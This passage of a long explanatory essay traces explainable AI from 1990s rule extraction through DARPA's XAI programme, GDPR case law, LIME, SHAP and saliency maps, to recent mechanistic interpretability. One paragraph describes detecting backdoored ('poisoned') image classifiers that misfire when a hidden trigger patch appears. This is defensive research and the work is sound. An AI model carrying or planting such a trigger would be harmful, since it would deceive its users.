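Berk preferred arrests to convictions because arrests predicted better, but David Rudovsky, a civil-rights lawyer quoted by Popp, objected that drug arrests depend on where the police are. Suppose people in two neighbourhoods use drugs equally often, but police catch one user in ten in the first and three in ten in the second. A model that rates the second neighbourhood three times as risky will match the arrest records perfectly. Testing it on held-out records will not reveal the mistake, because they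 contain the same bias. Homicide charges are probably less vulnerable to this bias than drug arrests, but the forests also used past arrests to make their predictions.

### Do doctors already rely on black boxes?

Defenders of opaque models argue that medicine should accept a well-tested program without knowing how it works, as it already does with some drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone understood how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium steadies mood. Defenders add that plausible explanations have harmed patients. Until trials showed that smaller operations worked as well, surgeons removed the whole breast and the muscle beneath it because they believed that taking more tissue would stop a cancer from returning.

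Regina Barzilay's example in Undark was the MRI scanner. The comparison with a neural network is loose, because engineers and physicists understand the scanner and a doctor can rely on their knowledge, while there may be no such expert for a network. Aspirin is a better comparison, since for decades nobody could explain how it worked. But an aspirin tablet contains the same molecule in every hospital, while a network may receive images from a different scanner or records that another hospital's staff fill in differently.

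Many programs also fall short of the standard set by the comparison with drugs. Isaac Kohane, a physician at Harvard, told Undark that much of medicine already works like a black box. His biggest concern was that no one really knew how well the new models worked, and he wanted hospitals to track the models' false alarms and missed cases over time. Zachary Lipton, a computer scientist, warned that researchers often test models on data "cobbled together from a bunch of sources", which may not represent any real clinic.

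Some defenders go further and call a preference for readable but less accurate models a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, reply that doctors may prefer a system they can interpret, and that designers should take this into account. This preference could affect how often doctors are right. Suppose they are right 80 per cent of the time on their own. If they follow a black box that is right 95 per cent of the time in a random half of their cases, they will be right in 87.5 per cent of all cases. If they follow a readable model that is right 90 per cent of the time in nine cases out of ten, they will be right in 89 per cent. The advantage would disappear if good trials persuaded doctors to follow the black box often enough, so the argument depends on how doctors behave.

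A 2025 review of the arguments on both sides, led by Blackman, found a compelling case against black boxes that act on their own, but not against every medical system that cannot explain its conclusions. A doctor who checks a program's reading of a scan can catch some of its errors without knowing how the program works.

### When is accuracy on held-out cases enough?

Michie would have said that a model that only predicts well meets just his weak criterion. For some jobs, that is enough. A machine that reads postcodes handles much the same handwriting every day, people notice its mistakes when letters go astray, and no single mistake does much harm.

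Accuracy on held-out cases is a good guide only while new cases resemble the old ones. Berk makes this a condition of his method and writes that otherwise the "formal justification for any forecasts breaks down". Hoadley noted that held-out cases usually come from the same period as the training data, so they cannot show how well a model will work when conditions change. He had a rare chance to test his 27-characteristic scorecard on borrowers from one, two and three years later, and it outperformed a smaller, more conventional scorecard each time. Even so, Fair, Isaac rebuilt some of its main models every 18 to 24 months. Breiman also proposed collecting new data and retraining when conditions change.

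Retraining works if the new data show the model's mistakes, but following the model's advice can keep some mistakes out of the data. A lender finds out when a borrower it accepted fails to repay, but not whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid. The pneumonia records had a similar gap for patients with asthma.

Parole boards have the same difficulty. Berk and Fink (2016), in *An Evaluation of the Impact of Machine Learning Forecasts on Board Decisions*, studied 35,842 records from parole interviews in Pennsylvania. The board released 61 per cent of prisoners when it had no forecast and 58 per cent when it had one. Nobody could observe whether the roughly two-fifths who stayed in prison would have committed a crime if released. A later test would therefore be unable to detect a forecast that had wrongly kept someone in prison.

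## How did the criticism lead to the research programme called explainable AI?

Researchers who wanted readable models had held workshops years before Breiman published his defence of opaque ones in 2001. In August 1995 Yves Kodratoff and Claire Nédellec organised one on machine learning and comprehensibility at a large artificial intelligence conference in Montreal. Kodratoff had published a "comprehensibility manifesto" the year before. In April 1996 Robert Andrews and Joachim Diederich, who had helped write the 1995 survey of rule extraction, held a workshop on that subject at the University of Sussex. Golea presented his proof at the workshop that finding the smallest set of rules for a network is hard.

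The route from these meetings to explainable AI was indirect. The name came from a military training game whose characters did not use machine learning. The American programme that made the name popular traced its history to expert systems and did not mention rule extraction.

### Why the work of the 1990s faded

Researchers lost much of their interest in rule extraction when neural networks went out of fashion again. Beaudouin and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of explaining networks contributed to past declines in machine-learning research. That seems doubtful for the 2000s, because many researchers moved to support vector machines and random forests, which were no easier to interpret. If opacity had driven them away from networks, they would have moved to decision trees, which are easier to follow.

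A better explanation is that the field rewarded accuracy, which anyone could measure on a shared data set, and had no agreed measure of comprehension. The results of rule extraction were also discouraging. Thrun had needed 10,000 rules to cover most of what one network did, and few researchers had shown that a doctor or engineer could use the rules they extracted. The work never stopped completely. Diederich, for example, went on to extract rules from support vector machines.

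### A training game for army captains

*A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021) traces the abbreviation XAI to a 2004 paper about Full Spectrum Command, a computer game that the US Army used to train infantry captains. The player commands about 120 simulated soldiers in a copy of the Army's urban training site at Fort Benning and gives each platoon a task, such as clearing a building (van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004, *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior*).

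The program then breaks the task down, sending one squad to secure the perimeter and the others to assault the building. It divides the assault by floor and then by room, and assigns each room to a team of four. Each task has conditions for starting, finishing and giving up, and a piece of C++ code that carries it out. The developers wrote all of this by hand, generally following Army doctrine, so the first "explainable AI" explained behaviour that was not learned.

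During a mission the program records every new task, new unit and shot, which can produce tens of thousands of entries. Afterwards the player replays the mission, clicks on a soldier and chooses from five questions about the soldier's platoon, such as what its mission is or how much ammunition it has left. The program looks up the platoon's state at that moment and uses it to fill in a sentence template. MYCIN had answered doctors' questions in much the same way, using a record of its goals and a set of templates.

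Early versions also answered questions about squads and smaller teams. The developers removed these answers, partly to keep captains' attention on platoons and partly because the answers exposed behaviour that did not match Army doctrine. Players had not been able to see these mismatches by watching the soldiers. The explanations had revealed faults that good performance concealed, as the critics of black boxes wanted.

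The system had the same limit that Clancey and Swartout had found two decades earlier. It could report that a squad secured the perimeter before the assault but not why that order mattered, because nobody had put the reason into the program. Van Lent and his colleagues proposed a remedy close to Swartout's, in which a planning program would derive the behaviour from basic principles and answer "why" questions by retracing the derivation. The Army evaluated the game in 2003 but did not test the explanations.

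The paper places itself in the tradition of MYCIN and Swartout's later work. It cites Debrief, a 1994 system that explained the decisions of a simulated fighter pilot, but nothing on neural networks. Debrief recalled the pilot's situation at the moment of a decision, changed parts of it, and checked which changes would have altered the decision. Researchers were applying the same idea, sensitivity analysis, to neural networks at the time.

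### Deep learning brings the complaint back

In 2012 a neural network with many layers won ImageNet, a contest to label photographs, with an error rate of about 15 per cent against 26 per cent for the runner-up. It had some 60 million weights, more than 3,000 times as many as NETtalk. Researchers soon wanted to know what such networks had learned. In 2014 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus published a way to project the activity of a hidden unit back onto the image, which showed roughly what the unit responded to. They used the resulting pictures to improve the network's design.

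The American defence agency DARPA began planning a programme on the problem in 2015, according to XAITK, a website for the programme's software. DARPA's call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), presents the problem as partly a result of AI's success. Early systems could print a trace of their steps because they reasoned with symbols that people could more or less read, but they were expensive to build and failed in complicated real situations. Learned models worked better because they built their own internal representations, which people could not read. DARPA's list of such models includes support vector machines and random forests as well as deep networks.

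This history covers expert systems fairly but leaves out the previous generation of neural networks. It does not mention that people complained about opaque networks in the 1980s, or that researchers spent a decade trying to extract rules from those networks.

### An assumed trade-off

DARPA wrote that there is an "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability. The most accurate methods, such as deep learning, were often the hardest to explain, while methods such as decision trees were the easiest to explain but less accurate. Gunning (2016), the programme's manager, introduced it to applicants with the slides *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, which showed the tension as a chart of accuracy against explainability. The programme aimed to make the methods more explainable without losing much accuracy.

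Gunning labelled the explainability axis "notional", so the positions on it were illustrative, not measured. The call for proposals gives no source for the tension between accuracy and explainability either, and one of the works it recommends gives evidence against it. Letham, Rudin and colleagues had reported in 2015 that short lists of rules predicted strokes about as accurately as leading machine-learning methods.

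Giving each method a single position on the chart is also misleading. Quinlan's chess tree would be at the readable end with all other decision trees, although a chess master could not understand it. Hoadley's scorecard would be placed below a neural network in performance, even though it slightly outperformed one on the same borrowers. The trade-off may be real for photographs and speech, where nobody had a readable model that performed nearly as well as deep networks, but that finding is specific to those tasks. By 2019 the programme's leaders, Gunning and Aha, had softened the wording, writing in *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* only that there "seems to be" a tension.

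### How DARPA set up the programme

DARPA asked for work along three lines:

- Deep explanation would change how deep networks learn, so that their internal features are easier to explain, or train a second network to describe the first.
- Interpretable models would be learned models with a more readable structure, such as rule lists or models of cause and effect.
- Model induction would experiment on any opaque model from outside and infer an approximate model that people could read.

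The explanations were meant for the people who would use the systems, not for their designers. DARPA's examples included an intelligence analyst deciding which of a program's recommendations to pursue and an operator judging whether an autonomous vehicle is fit for a new mission. Gunning's slides list questions such users would ask, beginning with "Why did you do that?" and "Why not something else?" MYCIN could answer both questions about its own rules. The list also includes when the system will fail and when to trust it, which a trace of a single decision cannot answer.

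The programme started in May 2017 and ran for four years. Eleven teams built explainable systems, and a twelfth, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation. The Naval Research Laboratory oversaw the evaluation. For the first 18 months the teams tested their systems on problems they had chosen themselves, and the remaining 30 months were for formal comparisons.

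DARPA did not set a total budget in its call. Gunning's slides put the expected cost at $800,000 to $2 million a year for each team that built systems, so eleven teams would have cost between about $35 million and $88 million over four years. *Team investigates artificial intelligence, machine learning in DARPA project* (Daigle, 2017) reported that a team led by Charles River Analytics would receive close to $8 million, which is at the top of the expected range for one team over four years.

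### Testing explanations on people

The programme differed most clearly from the work of the 1990s in how it evaluated explanations. Rule-extraction researchers had mostly counted rules and conditions. Gunning and Aha wrote that an automatic measure of explainability would be convenient, but that the real test was whether an explanation helped a person, which required experiments. They wanted to know whether users were satisfied, could predict what the system would do, performed their task better, and trusted the system when they should.

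The plan for the first experiments had four conditions. Some participants would use the new system with its explanations, some would use it without them, and some would see only partial explanations. A control group would use a standard opaque system. Comparing the first two groups would isolate the effect of the explanations, because both groups would use the same model. Comparing the new system with the standard one would show whether the teams had given up accuracy to make it explainable.

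By 2021 about 12,700 people had taken part in the programme's studies, according to Matt Turek's *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides by Gunning's successor. Some 10,800 of them worked through the experiments unsupervised, many presumably online, so most were probably not analysts or vehicle operators. Turek reported these general findings:

- People preferred systems that gave explanations to systems that gave only decisions.
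- Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need them.
- Explanations helped more when the system was wrong, and were especially valuable in unusual cases.
- The mental effort of interpreting an explanation could make people perform worse.

The preference for explanations is weak evidence, since people may also prefer a convincing explanation that is false. The finding about wrong answers is more relevant to the original complaint, because doctors and engineers wanted explanations largely to tell when to overrule a program. The finding about mental effort agrees with the experiments on simple games, where overly complex machine-learned theories harmed players. Turek did not give effect sizes for these findings, so it is hard to say how much the explanations helped.

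One study came close to measuring how accurately people understood a program from its explanations. Researchers at Rutgers University and GE Healthcare built a system that explained its diagnosis of a collapsed lung by showing radiologists similar images from its training data. The radiologists predicted the program's answer better than they predicted the condition itself, so they had learned something about the program that was distinct from medical knowledge. Attributing this to the examples would also require knowing how well radiologists predicted the program's answer without them.

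A team at Carnegie Mellon University worked on "poisoned" image classifiers, which an attacker has trained to give a wrong answer whenever a hidden trigger, such as a small coloured patch, appears in the picture. The team's tool generated altered images that suggested what the trigger might be, and a person then tested those possibilities. As of September 2020, people using the tool detected poisoned classifiers better than automated systems did alone. Pomerleau had searched for the grass in much the same way in 1991, but he had to think of the test images himself.

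Explanation tools can improve accuracy as well as reduce it. A method from Berkeley called guided zoom checks whether the part of an image that a network based its decision on resembles the evidence the network used in training, and corrects the decision if it does not. It raised accuracy from 82.3 to 85.0 per cent on bird species, from 86.9 to 88.3 on dog breeds, and from 87.5 to 88.9 on aircraft types. But the network was no more readable afterwards, so the result does not show that a readable model could have matched its accuracy.

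Another Berkeley project let people give a self-driving system advice as written rules. Turek reported that this increased trust significantly more than explanations alone. The pneumonia researchers had valued a similar ability in the 1990s, when they could correct the asthma pattern in logistic regression by changing one number.

### Did European law create a right to an explanation?

Surveys often name European law as a second cause of the revival. The European Union adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in April 2016 and applied it from May 2018. The regulation restricts decisions that a computer makes entirely on its own and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. People subject to such a decision have the right to demand that a human intervene, to contest the outcome, and to receive "meaningful information about the logic involved".

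Scholars disputed from the start whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. In June 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued in a paper at a machine-learning workshop in New York that the law would create one. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied that it did not. They pointed out that the phrase about obtaining "an explanation of the decision reached" is in recital 71, part of the preamble, and that recitals are not binding. On their reading, a company had to describe in general terms how its system worked, but did not have to explain its decision about a particular person.

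Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles disagreed with that reading in 2017, arguing that information about a system's logic is "meaningful" only if the person can use it, for example to contest the decision. Their argument seems stronger, because a general description of credit scoring gives a rejected applicant nothing specific to challenge. But the text did not settle the matter, and for years it was unclear what companies had to tell people.

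Many researchers took the stronger reading for granted. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review by DARPA's psychology team, cited Goodman and Flaxman and stated that users have a right to an explanation. It still called the regulation "proposed" nine months after it took effect. The claim helped researchers justify their work whether or not it was legally correct.

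The Court of Justice of the European Union largely settled the dispute on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, using an automated assessment, had rated her insufficiently creditworthy. The customer asked the agency how it had reached that result. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data.

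The court also said that handing over a complex formula or algorithm does not count as an explanation, because the person could not understand it. It may be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. If a company says that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court in charge, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

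The ruling requires an explanation to have two of the qualities that rule-extraction researchers had tried to measure. It must describe what the agency really did (fidelity), and an ordinary person must be able to understand it. The court's example is a form of sensitivity analysis, so it too can miss the reason for a refusal when either of two problems alone would have caused it. The ruling covers only decisions under the regulation's rules on automated decisions, so it would usually not apply to a doctor who merely consults a program.

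The law cannot have been the main reason for DARPA's programme. The agency was planning it in 2015, before the regulation passed, and justified it by the American military's needs. European law probably did more to spread the subject to banks, insurers and law schools. The legal demand was also older than the regulation, since a European directive of 1995 had already given people a right to know the logic involved in automated decisions about them.

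### One continuous line or a rediscovery?

Schwalbe and Finzel write that explainable AI "is not a new topic" and trace its development from John McCarthy's 1958 proposal for programs that reason in a formal language, through expert systems and early work on neural networks, to DARPA's programme. Beaudouin and colleagues also consider the subject decades old, but say that current interest in it makes people forget this.

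One way to test the two accounts is to look at the 20 works cited in DARPA's call for proposals. Six of them, including a MYCIN paper and the 2004 paper on Full Spectrum Command, deal with explanation in expert systems, military simulations and Bayesian networks (diagrams of how probabilities depend on one another). None of the 20 is about extracting rules from neural networks, and the works on neural networks all date from 2012 or later.

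The omission is most noticeable for model induction, because TREPAN had done that in the mid-1990s. The agency's example was LIME, a method that Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin had published in 2016. A call for proposals with 20 references cannot give a full history, but this one cited work on explanation from as far back as 1975 and still omitted the research closest to one of its three strategies.

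In a second 2016 paper, presented at the same New York workshop as Goodman and Flaxman's, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin cited Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN as an earlier way to learn a readable model from a black box's predictions. The documented link from rule extraction to DARPA's programme is indirect, because DARPA cited a different paper by the same researchers.

The link to expert systems is much stronger, and includes people and funding as well as citations. Beaudouin and colleagues note that Swartout's group developed its Explainable Expert Systems framework, described in 1991, within an earlier DARPA programme. William Clancey, who had found the gaps in MYCIN's explanations, wrote the 2019 review for the new programme with four others. Gunning and Aha also learned from that period that summarising a system's inner workings is not enough to make people understand it.

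Michie's ideas persisted separately, in work on "comprehensible" AI. Schwalbe and Finzel describe the ultimate goal of this work as ultra-strong machine learning, in which the machine's explanations make people better at a task. They cite the experiments by Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues that first put Michie's criterion into practice.

The change of name may have helped to hide the earlier research. Gunning and Aha say that DARPA chose "explainable" over words such as "interpretable" and "comprehensible" to emphasise explanations and the psychology behind them. The Montreal workshop had used "comprehensibility", and the neural-network researchers had written about "rule extraction", so a newcomer who searched for "explainable AI" would have found little work from either group. Even Schwalbe and Finzel, who set out to recover the history, date the first attempts to make neural networks'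 decisions transparent to the mid-1990s, although in 1985 Gallant had presented MACIE, which justified a network's conclusions with IF-THEN rules.

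## Have later explanation methods answered the original criticism?

By the time DARPA's programme ended in 2021, LIME, SHAP and saliency maps had become common ways to explain a model's conclusions. All three are feature attributions, which score how much each input contributed to one output. Because they explain one case at a time, people can apply them to models far larger than any from which researchers extracted readable rules in the 1990s, but the scores don't describe how the model behaves across all cases. To answer the original criticism, the scores also have to reflect the model accurately, remain stable, and be useful to someone.

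### How LIME, SHAP and saliency maps work

LIME applies TREPAN's idea to the neighbourhood of a single case. It makes many altered copies of the case, for example by deleting words from a document or greying out patches of a photograph, and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple formula to the model's outputs, usually

g(z) = b + w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ

where zᵢ is 1 if a copy keeps the original input i and 0 if it does not. Copies that resemble the original count for more in the fit. The w's are the explanation.

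Take the lending network that rejects anyone with either a recent default or very high debt, and an applicant who has both. Changing one detail at a time makes both seem irrelevant. LIME avoids this because it also tries the copy with neither problem, which the network accepts. But the size of the scores depends on how much weight that distant copy gets. If a copy with one change has weight r, and a copy with both has weight r², the best-fitting formula gives these scores:

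| r | Score for the default | Score for the debt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1/2 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1/10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Both reasons almost disappear again if the neighbourhood is narrow enough. A user of LIME has to choose the width or accept the software's default, and nothing about the network determines which width is right.

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, replaces that choice with a rule from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley had worked out how to divide the gains of a joint venture among its members. SHAP treats the inputs as the members. It adds them one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much the model's output changes when each one joins. The score for input i is

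φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in S have their actual values. With two inputs this reduces to

φ₁ = ½[v(1) − v(none)] + ½[v(1, 2) − v(2)]

For the rejected applicant, let the output be 1 for a rejection and 0 for an acceptance, and fill in missing inputs with those of a typical accepted borrower. Here is the calculation for the network above and for a more lenient one that rejects only people with both problems:

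| | Rejects for either problem | Rejects only for both |
|---|---|---|
| v(none) | 0 | 0 |
| v(default) | 1 | 0 |
| v(debt) | 1 | 0 |
| v(default, debt) | 1 | 1 |
| SHAP score for the default | ½(1) + ½(0) = ½ | ½(0) + ½(1) = ½ |
| SHAP score for the debt | ½ | ½ |

The scores are reasonable, and they always add up to the difference between the applicant's result and the typical one. A lender could fairly give both problems as its reasons. But the scores are the same for the two networks, even though the first applicant has to fix both problems to get a loan and the second has to fix only one.

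Correlated inputs also cause trouble for SHAP. Suppose a model uses income and ignores spending, but the two always rise and fall together. Researchers have defended two ways of filling in a missing income. One estimates it from the person's spending, which leads SHAP to give spending half the credit for the model's output. The other draws an income at random, which correctly gives spending a score of zero but may run the model on combinations of income and spending that no real person has.

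The number of sets also doubles with every input, as it did in the search for rules. Thirty inputs have about a billion sets, so SHAP software usually works from a sample of them or uses special structure in the model. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) lists instability among the causes of bad explanations. It gives the example of running a sampled SHAP calculation twice with different random numbers and getting a different set of important features each time.

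Saliency maps are used mostly for images. The basic version calculates how steeply the score for a label such as "dog" would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, and colours the pixels with the steepest slopes. The calculation resembles backpropagation but continues back to the image. Mozer and Smolensky noticed in the 1980s that extra input makes no difference to a unit near its maximum output. The slope there is close to zero, so a basic saliency map can miss pixels that matter. Integrated gradients, a later variant, therefore averages the slope along a path from a blank image to the real one. Guided backpropagation discards negative signals on the way back, which produces much cleaner pictures.

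### Explanations of networks that had learned nothing

A clean saliency map may not describe the network. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They took trained image networks, including one for ImageNet photographs, and replaced the weights with random numbers one layer at a time, starting with the layer nearest the output. This destroyed what the network had learned, so a map that depended on that learning should have changed. They compared the maps from before and after by eye and with numerical measures of similarity.

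Scrambling the network's weights changed the maps from plain slopes and from Grad-CAM, a method that works on a late layer. Scrambling the upper layers, where the network combines shapes into objects, barely changed the maps from guided backpropagation. In another test, the researchers trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised them. It was more than 95 per cent accurate on the training images but could only guess on new ones. Some methods still produced maps much like those for a properly trained network. An edge detector, which involves no training, also produced similar pictures. The maps had probably convinced people because they outlined the object.

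The test has limits. Alexander Binder and colleagues showed in 2023 that worthless maps can pass it if they change enough. They also pointed out that units which were highly active before the scrambling usually still contribute strongly to the output afterwards, so even a faithful map should not change completely. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence for a method, and a failure needs careful interpretation. However, a map that hardly changes after scrambling has erased everything the network had learned about objects cannot explain how the network recognised a dog.

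The same weakness has since turned up in newer methods. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that feature attribution and several ways of analysing a network's internal activity can all produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for the number of comparisons. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty and to test it against specific alternatives, a standard that few of the rule-extraction studies would have met either.

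### When two methods give different reasons

In a 2022 paper, Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues studied the "disagreement problem", which arises when different methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. They interviewed 25 data scientists, more than four in five of whom said they often ran into such conflicts. They then compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and several gradient-based methods, on data about criminal defendants and borrowers, and on news articles and photographs.

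One measure of agreement was the share of the k most important inputs that two explanations had in common. If one method lists income, age and debt as the three most important inputs, and another lists income, debt and job, the agreement is 2/3. Stricter measures also require the inputs to be in the same order, or to have the same sign, meaning that both methods agree on whether debt counted for or against the borrower. The methods often disagreed. When the researchers showed conflicting explanations to people who used such tools, most of these people either used rules of thumb, such as trusting a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

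Explanations can disagree without any of them being wrong. LIME with a narrow neighbourhood gave the default a score of 0.09, and SHAP gave it 0.50. Both calculations were correct, but they measured different things about the network. A doctor who sees only the scores cannot tell what each one measures, and a company with a choice of methods can pick the explanation it likes best.

### What feature attribution cannot guarantee

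In a paper published in 2024, Blair Bilodeau, Natasha Jaques and two colleagues proved that some attribution methods can be no better than guessing at a task people often use them for, which is working out how a model would respond to a change. The result rests on three assumptions:

- The scores are complete, meaning that they add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and a baseline.
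- The scores are linear, so that if a model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs.
- The possible models are varied enough that a model's behaviour close to one case can differ from its behaviour elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks easily satisfy this.

SHAP and integrated gradients meet the first two conditions. LIME and plain slopes generally do not, so the theorem does not cover them.

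A model with a single input shows why an input's score may not indicate how changing that input would affect the prediction. Suppose the model predicts a 30 per cent risk of a heart attack from a patient's blood pressure, and the average prediction is 10 per cent. Completeness requires the scores to add up to the difference, so blood pressure, as the only input, must score +20 points. In one model, a slightly higher pressure raises the predicted risk to 31 per cent, while in another it lowers the risk to 29. Blood pressure has the same score in both, so the score cannot indicate whether a lower pressure would reduce the predicted risk. It could if the model had to be a straight line, because a patient with above-average pressure and above-average predicted risk would have to be on a line that slopes upwards.

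This is a worst-case result, and many real models behave smoothly enough for the scores to be a fair guide. It is still damaging, because nobody can tell from the scores whether a particular network is one of these models. Bilodeau and colleagues recommended deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. In the blood pressure example, one more run with a slightly lower pressure is enough. This method is sensitivity analysis, which critics already had in the 1980s, and its usefulness depends on asking the right question.

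### Changing the case until the answer changes

A counterfactual explanation answers one such question directly by giving the smallest change to a case that would alter the model's output. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed it as a way to explain automated decisions to the people affected. In an example from their work that Browne and Swift discuss, an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have been enough for the loan. If the search for the smallest change can alter several details at once, it also distinguishes the strict lender from the lenient one, because the applicant must fix both problems for the strict lender and only one for the lenient lender.

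A counterfactual explanation is true of the model by construction, and anyone can check it by running the model on the altered case. But a single decision usually has many counterfactuals. Martens and colleagues imagine a lender that tells a woman she would have got a loan with a higher income, ten more years in her job and a much smaller request. The lender doesn't tell her that she would also have got it if she were a man.

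Browne and Swift found a deeper problem when the inputs are pixels. Since 2014 researchers had known that changes to a photograph too small for people to notice can make a network confidently mislabel it. They call these altered pictures adversarial examples. The calculation that produces them is formally the same as the one that produces a counterfactual explanation, but a person looking at the altered photograph learns nothing from it, unlike the loan applicant. Wachter and colleagues had suggested that a better measure of small changes, such as one that favours changing few inputs, would separate the two, but other researchers had fooled networks by changing one pixel. Browne and Swift concluded that the loan applicant learns something because inputs such as income are concepts that mean something to people. Individual pixels are not, so explaining a network that takes raw images as input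 requires finding out what its hidden layers represent.

### Rudin's alternative, and a reply

In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argued that courts, hospitals and lenders should use models that people can understand, instead of trying to explain black boxes. If an explanation matches a model in 90 per cent of cases, it is wrong in the other 10 per cent. The person reading it usually can't tell which cases those are, so they can't trust the explanation or, as a result, the model.

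Rudin's main example was COMPAS, a program that forecasts reoffending. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica approximated its scores with a standard formula that included race, and found that race was significant. Rudin objected that COMPAS might depend on age in a nonlinear way that the formula could not capture, and that the resulting error could look like an effect of race. Nobody outside the company could determine which explanation was right. She compared COMPAS with a model trained on the Florida records ProPublica had used. This model predicts a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. It was about as accurate as COMPAS, and a defendant could check it in a few seconds.

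Rudin took up Breiman's observation that many different models often fit the same data equally well, and reasoned that when there are many, one of them is probably readable. She did not claim that every problem has such a model. The evidence supports her fairly well for records with meaningful entries, such as ages and past offences. Hoadley's credit scorecard and the later pneumonia model also support her. The evidence is much weaker for photographs and ordinary text, where the readable models tend to be partly neural networks themselves. Readable models can also take longer to build. Shapiro's chess trees took him ten weeks.

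Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring replied for medicine that an explanation need not reproduce a model's process to be worth having. It may still help doctors predict when the model will fail, or help a doctor and a program to reach better decisions together. An experiment from the original LIME paper supports this. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using photographs in which only the wolves had snow behind them. They showed its predictions to 27 students who had studied machine learning, and then LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow:

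| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as something it might be using | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This was a real version of the tank story with a planted fault, and the explanations exposed it. The students were looking for one obvious mistake in a small set of pictures, so the result is only weak evidence that explanations would expose subtle mistakes.

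Whether Rudin or her critics are right seems to depend on what the explanation is for. An engineer looking for faults can use explanations that are right nine times in ten, because the engineer can test each suspected fault by running the model again. A rejected loan applicant gets only one explanation, and if it is wrong, the lender has given a false reason for the rejection.

### Do neurons mix unrelated concepts?

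Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to avoid approximations by studying the parts of the network itself, including its hidden units, which they usually call neurons. Their early results repeated what Sejnowski and Rosenberg had found in NETtalk. Anthropic (2023) recounted that one neuron in the image network InceptionV1 responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

The standard explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same neurons to represent several unrelated concepts. Two neurons can represent three concepts, for example, if concept A sets them to (1, 0), B to (−0.5, 0.87) and C to (−0.5, −0.87). A later unit can check for a concept by multiplying each number in its pair by the matching neuron's current value and adding the results. When A is present, this gives 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, so a unit that ignores negative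 totals detects only A. This works as long as the concepts rarely occur together. But all three concepts affect the first neuron, so its value alone has no clear meaning.

If networks work like this, researchers have to separate the concepts before they can interpret them. They usually do this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to approximate the first one's activity as a sum of a few patterns from a long list. The patterns are often easier to name than neurons, but because they come from an approximation, the explanation may again be unfaithful to the original network.

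In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued that the field had misread its evidence. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had helped to find the most influential example of superposition, in which InceptionV1 seemed to hide information about cars among neurons for dogs. He now thinks nothing later in the network retrieved that information. He attributes the messiness of InceptionV1's last layer to the network's design. In a version with the same size and training data, but with changes that other researchers had invented to make deep networks learn better, he found 99 to 100 per cent of that layer's neurons easy to interpret.

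Cammarata also looked at language models, which are neural networks that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or part of a word. In 2023 a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7 per cent of one model's neurons. In Qwen3-32B, a newer open model, he estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons have one main function and about 7 per cent have two related functions, when each neuron's positive and negative activity are counted separately. He says that what looks like a mixture of functions is often one function that grew out of another. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

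That example also gives a reason to doubt the 90 per cent figure. Someone who knows the history can see the connection, but a lenient judge can connect almost any two things. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the audits preliminary, and says the figure depends on what counts as one job and how much weak activity to include.

A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested descriptions of neurons by what people or programs could do with them, much as Michie would have wanted. AI agents wrote short descriptions of neurons in a related model. From a description alone, another model could identify with 95 per cent accuracy which passages would activate the neuron. This test was easy, because the other passages were random and rarely resembled the neuron's topic. A harder test switched off a neuron and replaced its strong activity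 with values guessed from the description. This repaired 73 per cent of the damage that a replacement could have repaired. Researchers in the 1990s rarely had such a measure of fidelity for a single hidden unit.

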